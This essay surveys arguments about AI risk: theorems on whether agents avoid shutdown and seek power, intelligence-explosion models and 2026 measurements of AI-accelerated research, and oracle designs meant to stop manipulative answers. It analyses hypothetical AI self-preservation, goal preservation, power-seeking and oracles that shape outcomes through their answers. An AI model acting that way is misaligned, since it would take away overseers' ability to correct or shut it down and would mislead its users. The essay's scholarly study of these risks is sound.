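The four-state example suggests that the chance of an agent preferring shutdown depends heavily on which states its training covered. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training fixed only A's reward, at 0.9, then shutdown is best only if its reward exceeds 0.9 and the rewards of B and C. The chance of that is about 9%. If training had instead fixed only shutdown's reward, at 0.9, the chance that another state was better would be about 27%. Both calculations treat the rewards outside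 training as random draws. A system that generalised sensibly from its training would have more predictable goals than this assumes, and one that generalised badly might have goals that were predictable but wrong.

### Random desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, and asks what follows from that alone. The imaginary agent, Sia, has desires sampled at random from all possible desires and always does what best serves them. In a single decision with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one is survival and the other is death. In the four-state example, staying on would lose its advantage if it led only to A.

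Gallow still finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia's desires are normally distributed and she has three options, two with certain outcomes and one that is a fair gamble between two other outcomes. The gamble comes out best about 30% of the time instead of a third, because its value is an average, and averages are less often extreme. But killing off humanity might leave a good deal to chance, because the outcome would depend on how people responded.

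There is also a bias towards keeping the same desires. If Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and a change of desires would make her choose *a*, then keeping her present desires lets her pick whichever she now prefers. This supports one item on Bostrom's list. However, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but their argument offers less reassurance about what an agent will do. Before the change, Sia still chooses by her present desires, like the paperclip maximiser, and in the example she would usually keep them.

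The third bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, is the closest to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a prize today or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for many days. She will probably wait on the first day, since only one of the many possible plans involves taking the first prize.

This is different from a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. A world without people might even offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions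 on her.

### How much power, and whose

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that the case for existential risk requires much more than Bostrom's claim. Many agents would have to want power so strongly that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Most people find money useful for many of their goals, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

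One of Thorstad's objections is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. A tendency to avoid shutdown might explain why nobody could stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues suggest a link by conjecturing that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They do not prove this, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else. An agent might decide to disempower people because they could switch it off, but that depends on how dangerous the attempt would be and whether the agent had an easier way to stay on.

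A more troubling objection concerns how the theorem counts final states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the four-state example, there are twelve final states in all, and the chance that staying out of Dreamland is optimal drops from three quarters to a quarter. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers could make AI much safer by telling it about Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that the nine states are much the same and value them similarly. In that case, its values are not random across states, and the original count was no guide to its behaviour either.

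A defender could count only states that differ in ways an agent might plausibly care about. That seems sensible and would probably leave more states outside Dreamland than in it. But it requires some idea of what agents care about, and the theorem was meant to work without one.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by rearranging its goals. Suppose that Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make Thorstad a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 increases the number of rearrangements that describe a criminal, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, in the bottom row of the table above, where training usually works, hundreds of extra outcomes hardly raise the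 risk.

The argument then depends on how often training works, and Thorstad's evidence on this is weaker. It includes an exchange in which Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused, which is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when it could act. Tests of self-preservation in language models provide more direct evidence about that.

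### A partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and Thorstad by defending a more modest claim. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one branch of a decision offers every lottery the other does and more, an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose that branch, because the agent can never do worse there and sometimes does better. If that branch extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

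Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive can bring about whatever would have followed its death by doing nothing. This assumes that the agent doesn't care whether an outcome results from its death or from its inaction. Gallow's Sia might care, which is partly why Gallow finds no general bias towards survival. Free information also fits the description, because an agent can always ignore it.

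Few real choices are so one-sided, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, at 1/3 each.
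- It can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the first power, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for the second. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second power, which gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the first. Without knowing how many outcomes would satisfy an agent, nobody can tell which power it would seek.

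The prediction becomes much firmer when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser would rank that at least as high as any other option, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If one AI system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most goals will make it tempting to try, unless the attempt would require large sacrifices or the system expects to do well without it. If many systems and people hold each other in check, as people mostly do now, much less follows from the theorem.

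Having power in Tarsney's sense also need not reduce anyone else's power. In a group of friends who would each accept any pizza another suggested, everyone has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify when seeking power means taking it from others.

### What changed along the way

The mathematics supported Russell's point that a machine could avoid shutdown without any survival instinct, since it can be enough that shutdown leaves fewer options open. It also corrected the informal argument, which treats survival as useful in itself. In the models, survival matters because it keeps choices open, and an agent may even risk its survival to gain more of them.

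But Omohundro's robot had a known goal, so one could ask directly whether being off would serve it. The theorem assumes ignorance about the machine's goals, although developers always know something about the systems they train. Its four-state world also leaves out other people, whose computers Omohundro's robot could steal. To judge a particular machine, it is probably better to argue as Omohundro did, starting with the best evidence about its goals and asking how staying on or gaining resources would serve them.

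## The self-improving machine

The paperclip argument also assumes that nobody can stop the machine. That is doubtful if the machine is only slightly cleverer than its owners, or if it has rivals as clever as itself. The usual argument that a machine could get far ahead of everybody comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

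Good had already sketched the idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962). He reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby, at many times the expense. For a little more money, they could probably build one with that of the baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In 1965 Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

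Good's reasoning implies that the second machine would be better than the first, but it doesn't establish how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on both.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument as a series of premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

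1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. The conclusion can therefore be true even if people prevent the explosion.

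For premise 1, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have it, should be able to do so faster. Premise 2 requires AI to be made by a method that people can extend. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Programmers, by contrast, can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

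Premise 3 is Good's argument, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers admits that this might fail. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, as Good said, but even an endless series of them would improve on the starting machine by only about 21% (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21).

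Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and for any other ability that rises along with that one. But this has to be shown separately for each ability, because skill at science might rise with skill at programming while wisdom might not. The paperclip argument depends on the abilities a machine would need to defeat people who tried to stop it.

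### The rate of return

Chalmers also discusses a "speed explosion", which Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AIs take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. Running twice as fast, they make the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level within that time. The laws of physics would prevent this, but Chalmers thinks the limit is probably far above human level.

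A small fixed delay removes the infinity. Suppose that every generation also needs three months to build and test its chips, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten this step. The pace then settles at nearly four generations a year. Intelligence grows by about 46% a year, which is fast but ordinary exponential growth.

A simple equation covers these cases:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here I is intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, c is a constant, and k is the rate of return, or how strongly current intelligence speeds up further gains. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, so intelligence initially rises at the same speed in every row.

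| k | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 999 years | never |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 61 years | never |
| 0.9 | 8.6 months | 10 years | never |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.1 | 8 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 23 months | 2 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 1 year | 1 year |

Growth is slower than exponential when k is below 1, exponential when k is exactly 1, and reaches infinity in finite time when k is above 1. This threshold is mathematically sharp, but it matters less for existential risk than its sharpness suggests. A thousandfold gain takes ten years at 0.9 and five at 1.1, and people might be in serious trouble either way. The difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is much larger, and Good's argument is compatible with both. The first doubling hardly helps to distinguish them, since it takes between six months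 and a year in every row.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort going into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1. Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, which makes k equal to 2. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

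The value of k also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If intelligence doubles every year, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, so the same machine has a k of 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. An estimate of k means little unless the scale measures something people care about.

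### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that machines may approach human intelligence but argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such fast growth to last. Many things grow explosively for a while. A well-known 1960 model fitted world population to a curve with k above 1, which reached infinity in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around eleven billion.

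Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

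As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers cited Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance, though their design abilities differed fairly little. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of the field, when all the easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

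The evidence about chips supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The percentage gain from a given amount of research fell 18-fold, and 18 is roughly three million to the power of 0.2, so the gain fell as I to the power of −0.2. With constant research effort, k would be about 0.8. If effort had risen in proportion to the chips' capacity, as it might if the chips were doing the research, k would have been about 1.8. The explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get steadily harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

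The result then depends on whether research ability grows as fast as the hardware, and here Thorstad's argument is much stronger. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of research ability, k falls below 1 again. A defender can answer part of this by pointing to the scale on which ability is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. It is less clear that this answer works for weather forecasts.

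A defender could also argue for much less growth than Thorstad disputes. According to *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, a standard that a well-coordinated group of human-level machines could meet. They expect a series of breakthroughs rather than one leap, although they add that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out". A few quick doublings might meet that standard. But Thorstad points out that slower growth gives rivals time to compete and people time to react, which weakens the case that a single machine would end up in control.

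### What the laboratories report

People can now check the argument against some measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looking for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

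The public can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and results on those tasks may not carry over to messier work.

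Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up may now be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about twelve times.

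This partly answers Thorstad, because progress accelerates in Cotra's model even though ideas get harder to find. But ten times the labour brings only twice the progress, so for the acceleration to continue, the better models have to speed up researchers by another large factor, and then another. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

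Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists quite different findings on the subject. The first is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The second is that some components of the work are being automated but humans remain involved.

Automating parts of research doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process by much. Suppose writing code takes a third of a researcher's time and AI takes over all of it. The research then goes only one and a half times as fast, however good the code is. If ideas are also getting harder to find, AI might do a growing share of the work and still only keep progress at its old pace.

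### Estimating k from the figures

The equation can be fitted to METR's figures, but the result is a good reason not to trust the fit. When k is above 1, the time needed for any fixed percentage gain falls linearly, reaching zero when intelligence becomes infinite. This calculation assumes that equal steps on Anthropic's index are equal percentage gains in capability. The midpoint of METR's earlier period is around the start of 2025, and that of the later one is April 2026. If a gain that took twelve months in the earlier period took 12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.3 months in the later one, the time needed reaches zero in 2027. Dividing by 1.4 instead gives 2029, and dividing by 1.1 gives the late 2030s.

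None of these dates is a forecast. Two points are too few to show the shape of a curve, and the calculation treats c as constant even though Anthropic's computing power and staff were changing. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but c can rise in other ways. For example, if coding assistants became good enough during 2025 to use throughout the company, the pace could double once, even with k at 1 or below, and then stay at the new speed. The first year's data would look much the same either way.

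DeepMind's finding is just as ambiguous. If progress there is not accelerating, k might be 1, which would give a straight line on an index like Anthropic's. But k might also be well below 1 if the company is adding enough computing power and staff to make up the difference.

The figures count against an extreme version of the bottleneck objection, in which AI help makes no difference to the pace of research because something else always holds it back. If METR is right, AI help did speed up research at Anthropic in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR was looking about a year ahead, and Thorstad's objection is about growth over many orders of magnitude. Even with a precise estimate of k today, we would not know its value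 for a machine a hundred times more capable, just as an accurate count of people in 1960 did not show when population growth would slow.

Better evidence would come from watching several more doublings and subtracting the effect of extra computing power and staff. That requires an index that still works as the models improve, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

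Until there is such evidence, a sensible forecast has to cover a wide range of values for k, from those that give a thousandfold gain within two years to those that put it sixty years away.

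## Oracles and tools: machines that only answer questions

If a machine might become far more capable than its makers, an obvious precaution is to build it so that it only answers questions. People could ask it how to cure a disease, read the answer and decide whether to act on it. The machine would only display text, whereas a paperclip maximiser does its damage by running factories.

Besides oracles, which answer questions, and tools, which have no goals of their own, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for commands. Faced with malaria, an oracle would describe a vaccine if someone asked, a genie would make a batch on request, and a sovereign with the goal of improving health might start work unprompted. A tool might print much the same description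 as the oracle, but an oracle can be an agent whose only actions are its answers, and it may choose those answers to serve a goal. Developers can confine an oracle physically, but its answers still affect the world when people act on them.

### Google Maps and the 2012 exchange

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, a powerful agent whose goals fit human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one could not be tested first.

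Karnofsky preferred a tool, and the model for it was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that begin the same way:

- Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
- The tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some good alternatives.
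- The agent then carries out the action.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it isn't programmed to maximise anything in the world. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but only by mistake. Almost all software could already run as a tool. Even Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud. Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of advanced AI.

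Some people had told Karnofsky that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others worried that it would have to act to gather data, but it could recommend what to gather and wait for approval. The remaining objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

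Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied later that year that the short programs hid most of the difficulty. No planner can check every possible action. Even with a Rubik's Cube, where the effect of every turn is known exactly, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that planned better than people would have to do original research of that kind. The plan it found would depend on the shortcuts in its search as well as on what the user wanted.

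Showing the plan to the user is also harder than it sounds. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool has to select a summary, so its program needs a criterion for which summaries are good. If it picks the one that makes the user's beliefs most accurate, it is choosing words for their effect on a person, much as an agent would. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

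That example only works if the program scores its answers by what happens after somebody reads them. Google Maps does not score what it displays that way, and a driver can compare the route with the map. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak against tools whose answers people can easily check, but much stronger against the tools Karnofsky hoped for, which would help with problems people cannot solve themselves.

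Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the default. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software needs their approval because they rarely notice the software that doesn't.

### The pressure to act

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason to expect more software of this second sort. People who approve a program's decisions slow it down, so a trading firm can act faster by removing them. They also contribute less as the program improves. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern adds that people who use Google Maps really want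 to get to their destination without having to drive.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can behave as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should answer at least as well. It can also choose which data to learn from and how long to think. Similarly, researchers who analyse a trial as the results arrive can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample. This shows that some freedom to act helps a learner, but choosing the next data point requires far less power than running a company, and a tool could be able to choose its data without being able to run a company. The economic argument is better because it holds however the machine works inside.

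*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best plan using the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than any of the user's staff, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. The user can refuse, but a competitor with a similar tool will have received similar advice and may follow it.

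In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that anyone needed a single general agent. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating, designing a spacecraft or checking another service's design. Some would still be agents, and one would develop new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, and they could speed up AI research without any machine rewriting itself. Developers could test the services separately and have independently built systems look for faults in each other's work.

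Drexler also addressed the worry about persuasive advice by proposing to score each plan as if the client will follow it. Suppose the client has a 50% chance of following a sound plan worth 10 and a 90% chance of following a flashy plan worth 8. The flashy plan has the higher expected value, 7.2 to 5, but Drexler's method scores the sound plan higher, 10 to 8, and the adviser gains nothing from being persuasive. Drexler warned that competition might still favour advisers that tell customers what they like to hear.

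Drexler thought that dangerous agents could still be built in a world of AI services. There is "no bright line" between the two, and services good enough to build almost anything would also make such agents easier to build. Drexler and Gwern therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler explains why people might not need one machine with open-ended goals, which is compatible with Gwern's account of why they would let each machine act without asking.

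### Forecasts that change what they predict

A machine that never acts can still change the world through its answers. Google Maps, for example, alters the traffic it predicts because many drivers follow its directions. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse such services of making traffic worse.

The effect is more dangerous when a forecast can make itself true. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that depositors will rush to take their money out of a bank. A forecast of 50% or more frightens them and makes a run 95% likely. A lower forecast reassures them and makes a run 5% likely. Both "5%" and "95%" are then accurate. One can score a forecast by its squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, so that a lower score is better:

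- "5%": 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- "95%": 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

A reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank, and a slight difference in accuracy could lead it to choose the one that causes a run. If frightened depositors made a run 97% likely, the forecast "97%" would have an expected error of only 0.0291. An oracle that maximised accuracy would then cause the run because panic was a little more predictable than calm. Gwern lists a general version of this among the problems that Bostrom raised for oracles, which is that an oracle can make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling what it has to predict. It might also steer its users towards easy questions.

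Useful warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody prevents the harm. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more brings in the central bank, which cuts the chance of a bank run to 5%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 95%. No forecast can then match the actual chance of a run. A forecast of 90% would bring in the central bank but have an expected squared error of 0.77. A forecast of exactly 50% would also bring it in, with an error of 0.25, while a forecast of 49% would not, with an error of about 0.26. Rewarding accuracy therefore heavily penalises a clear warning and gives almost no incentive to protect the bank.

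### Rewarding the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. They assumed the worst about the oracle, treating it as arbitrarily intelligent and ready to manipulate its readers if that brought more reward. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question.
2. In most cases the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
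3. In a few cases, which the oracle cannot foresee, an "erasure" hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the value it actually expects, and the negative of the squared error is one example. Only unread answers can earn anything, so the best answer is the value the oracle expects if nobody reads it. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward for every answer in the same proportion and leaves the best answer unchanged.

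If a run on the bank would be 10% likely without any forecast, this oracle answers "10%". The answer "95%" no longer scores as well, because a forecast that nobody reads can't frighten depositors into a run. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a diagram of what influences what. In the diagram, the state of the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that state.

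Even an oracle with no incentive to frighten people can do harm by answering. If a bank run would be 60% likely without a forecast, the oracle answers "60%". People who read this panic and withdraw their money, making the run 95% likely.

An oracle's answer may also become wrong because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When somebody read the prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, the trained network predicts 6. If somebody reads it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for the ones people read. A published prediction of 10.5 would be accurate, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but an oracle rewarded for finding that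 number would have a reason to influence profits.

The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check. To train an oracle to predict whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure. Users have to do without the erased answers, and they can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. No answers would be lost, but the oracle would depend more on the model being right.

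Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". A one-word answer leaves very little room for manipulation, but it can still start a bank run. They accept that this design works worst for questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

### Scientist AI

The counterfactual oracle is still an agent that maximises reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out to build a question-answerer that is not an agent. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances" (the ability to affect the world), and argue that an AI needs all three to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very limited affordances.

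Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by probability. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate how likely any answer to a question is. Training has to separate what people write from what is true. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", Scientist AI learns for certain only that somebody wrote it. The sentence may be there because it is true, or because the writer was mistaken or lying, and the program estimates the probability of each. A language model trained to imitate people learns what they would write, including their mistakes and lies.

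Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why such a program should not develop goals. Its training fits a fixed set of data, so it can't score better by changing the world. Each question has one correct probability, so the program can't choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. Longer theories also start with less weight, as in AIXI, and a hidden agenda that added 10 bits to a theory would cut the theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024. More computing power should bring the program closer to the correct probabilities, which would make it safer as well as more accurate.

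The bank run is a problem for the claim that each question has one correct answer, because either of two forecasts can prove correct if published. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and, like Armstrong and O'Rourke, suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. A second copy of the program would then assess whether revealing the answer might do harm. In the 60% case, it could withhold the forecast and prevent the panic, unless depositors knew the rule and took silence as a warning.

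Some of the other reasons are weaker than they look. Perfect training would produce the correct probabilities, but a real network will only approximate them, and nothing in the argument ensures that the remaining errors are harmless. Questions about imaginary worlds can easily contradict the program's knowledge, and those that do have no correct probability. The penalty for length depends on the language used to express the program's theories, and a good theory of human affairs must describe many agents anyway, so a hidden agenda might need few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

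The more practical difficulty is that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent should do to reach a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical safeguards, security and laws. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, develops the safety argument formally. It too covers only goals that arise within the predictor and does not settle whether using the predictor as part of an agent would be safe.

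LawZero intends the predictor to work alongside agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and another part of the system blocks the patch if the risk exceeds a set limit. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one of several safeguards and also calls for partly independent checks. Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. If Gwern is right that agents will be more intelligent than tools, that requirement will be hard to meet.

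LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to $300 million, Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026*. The main open question is how close a trained network can come to the ideal predictor in the argument, and the money should help to answer it.

### The 2012 arguments in 2026

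Karnofsky was right that great ability could come in the form of a tool. Language models gained broad knowledge by predicting text, and for several years people mostly used them by asking questions and reading the replies. This counts against Yudkowsky's earlier claim, quoted by Karnofsky, that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", but doesn't refute it completely. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although it had been trained only to predict text.

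But tools did not remain the default. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says developers are making their models act as agents because customers want it. Karnofsky had imagined that only a shortsighted and greedy programmer would release a powerful agent against conventional wisdom. Instead, large companies sell agents openly, and customers let a model run the code it suggests mainly to save time. Gwern's economic argument predicted this better than either side of the 2012 exchange.

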